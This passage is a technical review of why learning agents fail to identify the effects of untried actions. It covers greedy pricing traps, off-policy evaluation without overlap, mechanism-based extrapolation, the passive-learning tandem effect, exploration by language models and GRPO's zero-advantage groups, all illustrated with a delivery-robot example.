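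Suppose, for example, that a seller has no costs and every customer buys at 50p. At £1, either nine in ten customers buy or only one in ten does, and the seller considers the two cases equally likely. The seller values each sale at 85 per cent of the one before. Trying £1 is worthwhile at first because it earns the same 50p on average and also provides information. If the first customer refuses, the probability that £1 is the better price falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

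Another trial at £1 would now earn 18p on average, which is 32p less than the safe price. Even if that trial settled the question, the 10 per cent chance of gaining 40p on each later sale would be worth only about 23p after discounting. The seller should therefore return to 50p for good. If £1 is in fact the better price, this happens one time in ten. The seller has maximised expected profit but still does not know the effect of the higher price, so anyone who needs to know that effect for another purpose cannot rely on a profit-seeking seller to discover it.

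Rothschild's seller had a finite set of prices, but Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller can also get stuck when any price in a range is available. In their example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, but both give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1. If the seller comes to believe the second formula with probability two-thirds, the price that maximises the expected profit from the next customer is exactly 1. Because a sale at that price is equally likely under either formula, the seller's belief and price stop changing.

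If the seller starts with even odds on the two formulas, its belief in the second can approach two-thirds but never pass it. So if the second formula is true, the seller will never find out. If the first is true, the seller has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck, according to a formula that Harrison and colleagues derive. A price of 1 earns only 6 to 8 per cent less than the best price, so the seller might not notice anything wrong. Keeping prices a fixed distance away from 1 prevents the problem, and the total loss then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

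McLennan and a co-author consider more general problems in which one action produces the same distribution of outcomes whatever the truth is. They prove that if this action can trap a greedy learner, it can also trap an optimal learner that gives the future a small enough positive weight.

Keskin and Zeevi show how a learner can be drawn into such a trap. The learner chooses a control x and observes y = θ·x + noise, where θ is unknown. It sets x to its current estimate of θ, minus 1. If the estimate reaches 1, x is zero and the outcome is pure noise, so the estimate stays at 1. When the estimate is near 1, x is small and the outcomes contain little information about θ, which makes it harder for the estimate to move away. In 2,000 simulated runs with a true θ of 2.5, 20 per cent of the estimates settled at 1 and were still close to it after 30,000 steps.

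Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the true value if and only if the sum of the squared controls grows without limit. A control that shrank like 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, would just meet this condition, but one that shrank like 1/t would not, because its squares add up to only about 1.64. In that case, even an unlimited number of observations would give the agent only a finite amount of information.

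Random variation can prevent this. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) simulates prices for schemes that pay electricity customers to use less. Under a greedy policy, prices quickly settled at a value that differed on average from the best one. When random perturbations were added to the policy, prices converged to the best one.

### When varied circumstances do the exploring

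Greedy choice does not always get stuck. In another example from Harrison and colleagues, two S-shaped demand curves cross at a price of 0.95, which is therefore uninformative. As the seller's belief in the second curve passes 54 per cent, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, so the seller never charges 0.95. The expected error in the seller's belief then falls exponentially with the number of customers. The proof requires the sale probabilities under the two curves to differ by at least some fixed amount at every price the policy might choose.

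Keskin and Zeevi prove a similar result for their control problem. If the decision-maker knew in advance that θ was at least 1.5, the control would never fall below 0.5 and the estimates would converge to the truth.

Only some kinds of change in the environment can also help. Keskin and Zeevi repeated their simulation with a θ that moved back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, and 20 per cent of the runs still settled at 1. When the control is close to zero, changes in θ barely affect the outcome, so the decision-maker does not notice them. Greedy choice does escape the trap if θ moves away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that suitably limiting how many past observations the estimate uses can prevent incomplete learning without deliberate experiments.

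Variety in the agent's situations can work better, because it can change which action looks best. Suppose the time the robot saves in each corridor is proportional to the draught, x, with an unknown coefficient for each corridor. The draught blows from the east on half the days (positive x) and from the west on the other half (negative x). If the estimated coefficient is higher for the east corridor, the robot goes east when x is positive and west when it is negative. If the estimate is higher for the west corridor, it does the reverse. Either way, the robot uses both corridors about equally often and keeps learning about both.

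The general condition is called covariate diversity. For two actions, each with its own linear model, it requires that

E[X·Xᵀ·1(Xᵀv > 0)] ≥ λI for every nonzero v,

where X is the list of features that describe a situation, v is any possible difference between the estimated coefficients of the two actions, λ is a fixed number above zero and I is the identity matrix. The indicator 1(Xᵀv > 0) selects the situations in which one action looks better. The condition therefore says that, whatever the current estimates, each action looks better in some situations, and the features vary in every direction among those situations. Information about both actions then grows in proportion to the number of trips, so both sets of estimates converge to the truth.

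The condition fails if one action may be better by the same amount in every situation. This constant difference adds a feature that always equals 1, and a run of bad luck could then make going west look worse on every possible day. The robot would stop going west, as in the vase example. So the condition excludes cases where the agent might wrongly conclude that an action is never worth taking.

The result also depends on the linear model. Once the estimates have settled, the robot always takes the same corridor for a given draught, so overlap fails in every situation. When the draught is easterly, its estimate for the corridor it does not take comes entirely from days with a westerly draught. If the effect of a draught depended on its direction in a way the model left out, the estimate could be wrong and the new data would not reveal the error.

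### The effect of changing the learner

For an agent that keeps learning, we can also ask how a single experience affected what it eventually learned. Suppose the robot breaks a vase on an early westward trip and updates its policy. If this update had been smaller, the robot might have gone west more often and collected different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) studies when a log is enough to identify the effect of such a change on the final learner.

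One calculation keeps the later log unchanged and recomputes the updates. Rege calls this "replay", but in the previous section that word meant running the agent forward again from a restored state, which this calculation does not do. I will call it a fixed-log calculation.

Rege instead wants to measure the effect of changing the size of the update, with everything up to the early trip kept the same and the altered learner collecting its own data from then on.

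A log identifies this effect if the learner influences its later data only through its choice of actions. The situations it meets and the outcomes of its actions may depend on the earlier history, but not directly on the learner's internal state. In that case, the probability of any later sequence under the altered learner, divided by its probability under the original one, is

Πₛ π_altered(aₛ | xₛ) / π_original(aₛ | xₛ),

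where xₛ is the situation at step s and aₛ the action. The probabilities of situations and outcomes are the same for both learners, so they cancel. An analyst who knows the update rule and the action probabilities can calculate this ratio and reweight the log. The original learner must also have had some chance of producing every sequence that the altered one could produce, and the log must be enough to evaluate the final policy. The ratio is again a product over steps, so long runs make the estimate noisy.

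Identification fails if the environment responds to the learner's internal state in an unknown way. For instance, staff might read about an update to the robot's software and move the vase before the robot has done anything differently. In Rege's counter-example, the learner's state θ is zero after the first round in every logged run. The second-round outcome is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)), where γ is unknown, so the logged outcome is 1 half the time whatever γ is. But a small change in the weight of the first update changes the average outcome at a rate of γ/4. This rate is +0.5 if γ is 2 and −0.5 if γ is −2, and the logs are the same in both cases.

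Rege also proves that fixed-log calculations cannot, in general, show how altering the learner would affect which data it receives, even if the analyst performs one for every possible continuation and knows how likely each was originally. These calculations show only how the altered learner would respond to given data.

The fixed-log calculation can get the sign wrong. In one of Rege's examples, a learner starts with a one-quarter probability of choosing option 1, tries it, receives a reward and raises that probability to one half. Suppose option 1 always gives a reward, option 2 gives one 95 per cent of the time, and the second update uses a large learning rate of 2. Under Rege's formulas, the true effect of the first update's weight on the final probability of choosing option 1 is about +0.25 per unit of weight, but the fixed-log calculation gives about −0.01.

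The difference arises because the second choice almost determines the final policy. If that choice earns a reward, the learner ends up choosing that option 98 per cent of the time. Giving the first success more weight makes option 1 more likely in the second round, but the fixed-log calculation holds the second choice constant. The calculation includes only a smaller effect in the opposite direction, which comes from how the update rule scales its steps.

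The two calculations agree more closely when updates are small. Rege proves that if every action's probability stays well away from zero and one, the gap between the calculations shrinks with the square of the learning rate once that rate is small enough. Halving the learning rate then cuts the gap to about a quarter.

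## What assumptions can replace missing actions

The proofs in the last two sections assume that the outcomes of the actions an agent has tried place no limit on the outcomes of the actions it has not. In practice they often do. Someone who has dropped ten wine glasses on a stone floor can predict what will happen to the eleventh, and an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold a lorry without driving one across it. An agent that had to try every action in every situation would also do a great deal of damage. Chen and colleagues describe nine families of methods that various sciences use when their data do not cover the question. In their account, each family keeps part of the answer by giving up something else.

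### Outcomes that change slowly

The robot picks its corridor by coin toss during the day and always goes east at night. By day, the vase survives 90 per cent of westward trips. Suppose the last coin toss is at 6 p.m. and all the night trips are at 8 p.m.

If the survival rate for westward trips changes by at most 0.05 per hour, then two hours after the last coin toss it must be between 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.8 and 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 1. The vase survives 70 per cent of eastward trips, so the effect of going east at night is between −0.3 and −0.1. A tenth of all trips are at night, so the overall effect is between −0.21 and −0.19, compared with a worst-case range of −0.21 to −0.11.

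Khan and colleagues give the general formula. Let μ(x) be the average outcome of an action in situation x, d(x, x′) the distance between two situations, and L the fastest rate at which the average can change. For a situation x in which the agent never took the action,

max [μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′)] ≤ μ(x) ≤ min [μ(x′) + L·d(x, x′)],

where x′ ranges over the situations in which it did. They prove that the assumption supports no tighter range than this one.

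Someone has to choose L, and the log can be used to rule out values that are too small but not to confirm that a value is large enough. For example, if westward survival fell from 0.96 at 5 p.m. to 0.9 at 6 p.m., a limit of 0.05 per hour would be too small. But if a caretaker switches off the lights in the west corridor at 7 p.m., the survival rate might drop to 0.3 within a minute, and nothing recorded on daytime trips would indicate that this could happen.

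Khan and colleagues therefore advise analysts to work out how large L could be before their conclusion fails. Going east at night harms the vase if the westward survival rate at 8 p.m. is above 0.7, which is certain if L is below 0.1 per hour. Someone who knows the building can then judge whether the rate could change faster than that.

Khan and colleagues used records from Yahoo's front page to simulate a policy that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then estimated ranges for the click rates of less restrictive policies. With L = 1, these ranges were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than the worst-case ranges. A model fitted to the log that gave single estimates instead of ranges overestimated the click rates.

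Smoothness is less useful when each situation has many features, because most situations are then far from each other. The ends of the range also become harder to estimate. According to the convergence rate that Khan and colleagues prove, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data with one feature and 128 times as much with five, ignoring logarithmic factors. Smoothness across situations does not help the original robot at all, because it has never gone west in any situation.

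### Outcomes with a known form

A stronger assumption can narrow the range to a single number. Suppose the westward survival rate changes linearly over the day and is 0.94 at 2 p.m. and 0.90 at 6 p.m. It therefore falls by 0.01 per hour, so it must be 0.88 at 8 p.m.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, work out exactly which assumptions of this kind are enough. They consider every pair of worlds that an analyst's assumptions allow. The assumptions identify the average effect if and only if at least one of these statements is true of every pair:

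- The action has the same average outcome in both worlds.
- The situations have different distributions in the two worlds.
- The recorded cases in which the agent took the action have different distributions in the two worlds.

The assumptions must rule out any two buildings that produce the same log but have different average outcomes. Cai and colleagues show that assumptions can do this even when a fixed rule decides every case, as when every pupil above a certain mark receives a scholarship. Analysts usually estimate the effect of such a scholarship only for pupils near the cut-off, but under mild assumptions about the distributions, the data identify the average effect for all pupils.

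The condition also shows that this helps little when a robot always goes east. Its log contains no westward trips in either world, so the third statement is never true. The analyst can satisfy the condition only with assumptions that already determine the average westward outcome for any given mix of situations, which amounts to assuming the answer.

Even when an assumption identifies an effect, estimating it may take an enormous log. For example, the probability of surviving a westward trip might be constant at 0.9, or it might be 0.9 − 0.005 × 10ᵗ, where t is the number of hours after 6 p.m. These two curves differ by at most half a percentage point during the day, but at 8 p.m. the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.4. Both are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Two analytic curves that agree throughout an afternoon agree everywhere, so unlimited daytime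 data would show which is right. But even at 6 p.m., when the daytime gap is widest, the log would need about 14,400 westward trips for the gap to reach two standard errors.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) instead places the restriction on the errors of a model that predicts outcomes. Suppose the robot goes west whenever the east corridor is blocked and east whenever it is clear. Overlap fails given the corridor's current state, because the robot then always takes the same route. But given the corridor's state an hour earlier, both routes have some probability. Tamano's method weights trips by these probabilities and uses the outcome model to account for the current state.

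The resulting estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier state and action, the model's error is the same whatever the current state. For westward trips, the model's error would have to be the same whether the east corridor was clear or blocked. We can't check this from the log, because the robot never went west when the east corridor was clear.

### Filling the gap with a mechanism

An engineer could measure the west corridor and the trolley and calculate whether the trolley would hit the vase. This can help even a robot that has never gone west, because the information comes from measurements and physics.

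Medical researchers use a similar approach in *digital twins*, which are simulations of individual patients that often combine known equations with learned components. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, points out that a twin's answers look the same whether or not similar patients have ever received the treatment. Cao therefore splits the average outcome of a treatment strategy into two parts:

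ψ = p·ψ_in + (1 − p)·ψ_out.

Here p is the share of patients whose type sometimes follows the strategy, and ψ_in is their average outcome, which we can identify from the data. The average outcome for everyone else, ψ_out, depends on the mechanism.

Cao tested the method on simulated patients taking a weight-loss drug, estimating how much weight they would have lost after 78 weeks if they had all stopped the drug at 26 weeks. About a tenth of the patients had lost at least 12 per cent of their weight by 26 weeks and had no side effects, and these patients never stopped. The mechanism was a set of equations for energy intake and use. Patients' weights before treatment contain information about how strongly appetite rises as weight falls, and their weights during treatment contain information about what the drug does. The equations combine the two to predict what happens after stopping, even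 for a type of patient who never stops.

The equations may be incomplete. In the simulation, patients who stopped still ate somewhat less than before, which the equations left out. Cao lets the twin depart from its equations by up to ε and reports a range of outcomes for each ε. If ε is zero and the data identify the equations' parameters, there is one answer. As ε grows, the range can widen to the worst case.

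All 200 simulated datasets ruled out the exact equations and every tested departure up to a quarter of the true size. For each larger departure tested, the range included the true outcome in at least 99.5 per cent of datasets. A regression that extrapolated without a mechanism was wrong by about half a percentage point of body weight, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

With ε at its true value, the range for patients who never stopped was about 2.85 percentage points wide. These patients were only 10.6 per cent of the total, so this added about 0.3 points to the uncertainty about the overall average. For the other patients, the choice of mechanism hardly mattered. Four versions of the twin gave answers with a standard deviation of 0.66 points, and a correction based on which patients had actually stopped reduced this to 0.03.

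As with L, the data can show that ε is too small but never that it is large enough. If a change in insurance cover led some patients of the missing type to stop, their results might rule out further values. In Cao's simulation, this check ruled out no values that the original data had not already ruled out. The simulation was also favourable in one respect, since the twin's learned component could represent exactly what the equations had left out, which may not be true in a real application.

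### Avoiding untried actions

An agent can also leave the effect unknown and avoid the action. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) first shows how ignoring the gap can make a bad policy look good. Importance weighting leaves untried actions out of its sum, which is the same as giving them a reward of zero. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible. A bad policy takes untried actions 60 per cent of the time, and each would earn −1. Its true value is −0.7, but the estimate omits −0.6 and comes out at −0.1. However large the log, the policy looks as good as one whose value really is −0.1.

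Sachdeva and colleagues compared three responses on logs that they constructed from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset.

| Response | What happens to untried actions | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the actions | The new policy may never take them | It loses any good action that the old policy never tried, and has to consult the old policy before every decision | Poor, probably because the best actions were often among those excluded |
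| Extrapolate the rewards | The learner assumes the lowest possible reward or predicts one with a fitted model | The lowest reward may be far too low, and the model's predictions may be wrong by an unknown amount | Assuming the lowest reward tended to beat restricting the actions but gained little from more data; predictions did better until the model lacked relevant inputs |
| Restrict the policies | The new policy may take them with a total probability of at most κ | The estimate can be wrong by up to κ times the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign | Good on both datasets, and independent of any outcome model |

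Restricting the policies requires knowing how often a new policy would take untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this frequency equals one minus the expected importance weight. Suppose the robot that tosses a coin by day switches to "always west". Westward daytime trips make up 45 per cent of the log and have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, while all other trips have a weight of zero. The average weight is therefore 0.9, and subtracting it from one gives 0.1, the share of trips at night, when the robot has never gone west.

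*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) considers only policies that multiply the existing odds of an action. If a robot goes west on 10 per cent of trips, the odds of going west are 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 1 to 3, or 25 per cent of trips. If consistency and exchangeability hold, the data identify the value of any such policy without overlap. But if the robot never goes west, the odds are zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero.

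Assuming the lowest possible reward for untried actions is a form of *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of options whose results are uncertain. Pessimism can produce a good policy without identifying the effects of the actions it avoids. Suppose a robot has used both corridors in every situation but has never stayed in the loading bay. The vase survives 70 per cent of eastward trips and 95 per cent of westward ones. A pessimistic robot assumes that the vase would always break if the robot stayed in the bay, so it goes west. The survival rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so going west is within 5 percentage points of the best possible result.

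The robot still cannot tell whether its trips endanger the vase. Compared with staying put, going west changes the survival rate by somewhere between −0.05 and +0.95. The robot might be responsible for all or none of the five vases in a hundred that break on westward trips. Using the pessimistic value as the baseline for a side-effect penalty would be worse than having no baseline, because the robot would get credit for saving 95 vases in every hundred trips just by leaving the loading bay.

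### Data from other agents

Another agent's log may contain the missing trips, for example if a courier company's robot also delivers in the building and sometimes goes west. Using that log raises the problem of exchangeability again, because the other robot may have chosen its routes for reasons that the log omits.

*Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this with a grid on which both the agent's moves and the wind change its position. The demonstrator can sense the wind. When it is in the top-left corner and the wind is blowing south, it moves right and ends up diagonally below, closer to the centre. To a learner that cannot sense the wind, the log seems to show that moving right carries an agent diagonally. Three standard methods applied to this log misjudged the value of a policy that heads for the goal regardless of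 the wind.

Zhang and Bareinboim derive ranges that are valid even if the demonstrator had hidden reasons for its choices and never took some actions. For a single step, these ranges match Manski's worst-case bounds. Suppose the courier's robot goes west on 40 per cent of its trips and the vase survives 90 per cent of those. If the robot always went west, the survival rate would be between 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.6 = 0.96. If we knew that it had chosen its direction at random, the rate would be exactly 0.9. The range and the exact rate each apply to our robot only if the two trolleys affect the vase in the same way.

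Language models are pretrained on records of what a vast number of other agents did, including reports of deliberate experiments. A model may therefore know the effects of actions it has never taken, and it may even learn how to experiment, which the next section covers. But text often omits why people acted as they did, and the model is then in the same position as the learner that cannot sense the wind. A published effect may also not apply to the model's situation.

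### What broad competence implies

An agent's abilities may be evidence of what it knows. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough set of changes to that environment. The proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed, and it recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision switches.

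Suppose an agent decides each day whether to insure a vase, at a price of half its value. We tell it that tomorrow someone will smash the vase with probability q, and that otherwise the fire door will be propped open. An optimal agent buys insurance once the probability of a breakage passes one half. If it starts buying when q reaches 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8b = 0.5, where b is the probability that the vase breaks when the door is propped open. So we can work out from the agent's decisions alone that b is 0.375. With enough changes of this kind, we could recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect the agent's payoff, except in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

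This theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as buying insurance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act on their environment and can pursue many different goals. A goal may consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

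√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and we infer from its action which one is more achievable. We might ask the robot to make 100 westward trips and to signal at the start whether it will aim for at most r breakages or more than r. The value of r at which its answer switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of the breakage rate. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell far short of the standard the theorem requires.

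The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, that its policy is deterministic, and that every state can be reached from every other. The delivery robot's building meets the last condition only because the staff replace the vase. The theorem would not apply if a broken vase stayed broken, so it does not cover irreversible side effects. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

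Even if an agent is optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state, its policy places no useful limit on any transition probability. For example, if a robot goes west because the vase is more likely to survive there, its choice shows which survival rate is higher, but the rates could be 0.9 and 0.7 or 0.2 and 0.1. The bound is infinite when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can do better.

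Competence at one narrow task doesn't guarantee that an agent has identified the effects of its actions either. If the east corridor is shorter, always going east is the fastest way to deliver the post in both the clumsy-robot building and the slamming-door building. The robot's policy is the same in both, so nobody can infer from it which building the robot is in. Examining the robot's internal parameters would not help, because training on identical logs produces identical parameters.

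The theorems show what a broadly competent agent must know, but not how to learn it. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot adapt as their theorem requires, if its training data do not identify that model. Even a perfect model of this kind would not determine whether the vase that broke this morning would have survived a trip west. We would also need evidence that the robot can achieve goals that involve going west before we could rely on the theorem. The most direct way to get that evidence is to watch the robot try, and those attempts would add the westward trips missing from its log.

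## Controlled experiments on agents that learn from narrow data

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled kittens in pairs so that both kittens in a pair saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only the kitten in control learned to see properly. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar experiment on artificial agents to test whether data good enough for the agent producing them are also good enough for an identical agent that only watches.

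### Two identical learners

The agents learned to play Atari video games. Each used a neural network to estimate the future reward from each available action, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The two networks had the same design and learning rule, and differed only in their random starting weights. The active agent played and stored its experience, and both agents then updated their networks on the same batches of that experience in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests and did not learn from them.

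The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that its active partner learned from. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect and found it across 57 Atari games and several simpler environments. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states in the active agent's data, on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew during training.

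Different starting weights do not explain the failure. In a "forked" version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy learned from that play. Although the copy started with the same good policy that was generating its data, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. The decline was slower when the copy learned from a fixed store of the original's last million steps of training, which came from many successive versions of the policy.

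The active agent took a random action some of the time. The gap between the passive and active agents' scores narrowed when Ostrovski and colleagues raised this share and widened when they lowered it. They also added randomness to the game itself, by having it sometimes ignore the chosen action and repeat the previous one, but this made no substantial difference. Like the noise that pushes the steering robot off its line, this randomness varies what happens to the agent but not what it chooses to do in a given situation.

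When both agents played and the passive one trained on a mixture of their data, the performance gap between them shrank greatly if 10 to 20 per cent of the mixture was the passive agent's own. With an equal mixture, the gap disappeared.

### Missing data and bad extrapolation

Because the active agent sometimes acted at random, every action had some chance of appearing in every state it visited. Overlap therefore held in those states, so the tandem effect does not demonstrate the proofs in earlier sections. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that an agent storing a separate estimate for each state and action could avoid the errors, given enough data. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so its estimate for a rare action depends heavily on what it has learned about common ones. The resulting error can persist even with unlimited data of the same kind.

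Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes estimation errors more harmful. Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 10 points and nine rare ones are worth 8 each. The passive agent estimates the usual action correctly, but its estimate for each rare action is independently 3 points too high or 3 points too low, with equal probability. The probability that at least one rare action has an estimate of 11 is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8 per cent, so the agent almost always picks an inferior action. An active agent with the same errors would try that action, receive 8 points and lower its estimate, but the passive agent never gets this correction.

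Further tests supported this explanation. Both agents learned partly from their own earlier estimates, which can amplify errors, so the researchers trained the passive agent towards the active agent's estimates instead. This stopped the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only slightly. In another test, a forked copy learned only to predict the total reward that had followed each action in the original's games. It predicted these rewards well, but its play collapsed because it misjudged the actions that the original rarely took. Extra training on the same data made passive agents worse. The gap shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive network learned to match the active network's estimates for every action, including rare ones.

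So an agent can fail because it extrapolates badly, even when its data identify the effects it needs. A better network or learning rule might fix that, but neither would help a robot whose log contains no westward trips. The active agent's success also doesn't show that it knows the effects of its actions. It corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but its underestimates may remain, as they do for the robot that never goes west again after breaking one vase.

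Later experiments make the benefit of a little self-generated data look less certain. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had two agents share data from 55 Atari games. One agent generated 90 per cent of the data and the other 10 per cent, and both trained on the same batches. The less active agent still did much worse. The problem also affects teams of agents that pool their data to explore more widely. In teams of ten, where each agent produced a tenth of the data, members usually did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data, all of it self-generated. However, they did better than the less active agent in the pair, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that data from many different policies are valuable.

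*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tandem experiment to agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and then practise inside it. Across 31 tasks, mostly simulated robot control, passive agents tended to do worse, even though the way a robot's limbs move does not depend on which agent controls them. Practising inside the model taught the passive agents to exploit its errors, which then led them into situations where they had little data. In a simple maze, the places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's route.

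Skilled behaviour was particularly poor training data. Passive agents did worse when they learned only from the second half of the active agent's record, when that agent was already proficient, than when they learned from the whole record. Letting them collect 10 per cent of the data themselves restored their performance. So did letting them collect data only when the model's error on the agent's own runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored runs. Under this rule, the new data averaged less than 6 per cent of the original store.

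### Learning how to experiment

A passive learner can also learn a method for discovering effects that are absent from its data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert experimenter solely by predicting its actions. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new set of causal relations. The expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and took the best action.

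In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which E depended mainly on D. The agent carried out its own experiments, discovered the link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more often than those of four simpler rules, one of which was to repeat whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of the target. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

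This success depended on several conditions. The agent had to be able to intervene during the test. Agents that had only watched the variables change on their own, or had skipped the first phase altogether, did much worse. Training also had to cover enough different causal structures. The main experiment used 1,277, and the agent handled new links less well with 428 and poorly with 195. The training data also had to contain experiments and their results, which an ordinary log of competent behaviour may not.

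Harder tasks also required explanations. In one, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in whichever feature currently mattered. It could find out which feature that was by altering objects and seeing what earned a reward. Agents learned to do this much more readily if they also had to predict short explanations of each result. Explanations helped even when the rewarded object was unique in all three features, so that the rewards could not show which one mattered. Agents later chose by whichever feature their explanations had described, such as shape or texture. An agent trained this way would follow a false explanation just as readily.

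Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could solve cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The examples also had to show complete sets of experiments. If the expert in them stopped as soon as it found the answer, the model did much worse when texture was the feature left out, because none of the examples tested texture.

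These results are compatible with the tandem effect because the two kinds of passive agent had to learn different things. The tandem agent had to learn what each action does in one particular game, from a record in which most actions were rare, and it could not learn from its own play. Lampinen's agent had to learn only a procedure, because it could discover the effects through its own experiments during the test, then remember and use the results. It also copied the expert's actions instead of choosing whichever action had the highest estimate, so it had less opportunity to act on its own errors.

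A delivery robot might read how other robots tested the corridors in other buildings, and learn to try each route several times and count the broken vases. But it would still know nothing about the west corridor in its own building until somebody let it go there.

### How thoroughly language models explore

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how thoroughly language models explore when they have no task. They placed each model in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The model had up to 100 steps to learn whatever it could. Its score was the percentage of listed facts it discovered, such as which places it could reach and what it could do with the objects there.

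The model then summarised its findings, and the small model Qwen3-4B used the summary to attempt tasks in the same environment. Because Qwen3-4B always attempted the tasks, any change in its success rate came from the summary. The table gives averages over the three environments.

| Exploring model | Facts discovered | Change in later task success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
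| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |

The small models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and their summaries did slightly more harm than good. Opus 4.5, the newest and strongest model in the comparison, found most of the facts, so not all language models share this deficit. The score is also an imperfect guide to usefulness, since Qwen3-4B discovered fewer facts after task training, yet its summaries became less harmful. Discovering that a door opens is also much easier than identifying an effect that varies from one attempt to the next. For example, a robot could see both corridors and still not know how often a trolley breaks the vase in either.

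### How reinforcement learning narrows behaviour

The task training in the last two rows used GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score r. The training then makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. If all the answers score the same, every rᵢ − r̄ is zero. The model then learns nothing from their scores, whether all the answers were excellent or all were terrible. (In practice, the formula adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

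*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calculates how often all the answers to a prompt score alike when each either succeeds or fails. If each of G answers succeeds with probability p, the chance is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, this is less than 1 per cent if p is 0.5 but about 92 per cent if p is 0.01 or 0.99. The method therefore learns mostly from prompts that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

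Suppose a robot trained in this way makes eight deliveries, all by the east corridor, and scores 1 for each. These scores give it no reason to change its behaviour. The same would be true if four of the trips had gone west and only the eastward ones had broken vases, because the score measures only delivery. The log would then contain evidence about the vases, but the training would not use it.

Uninformative groups are common. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40 per cent of the runs used to train an agent had an advantage of zero. Stopping unpromising groups early reduced this to about 28 per cent and made the average training signal 1.16 times as strong. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a higher share of problems with no successful answer predicted worse performance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes safety training in which GRPO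 learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts. The paper suggests this was because the answers to each prompt soon all scored alike, but the researchers did not record how often this happened.

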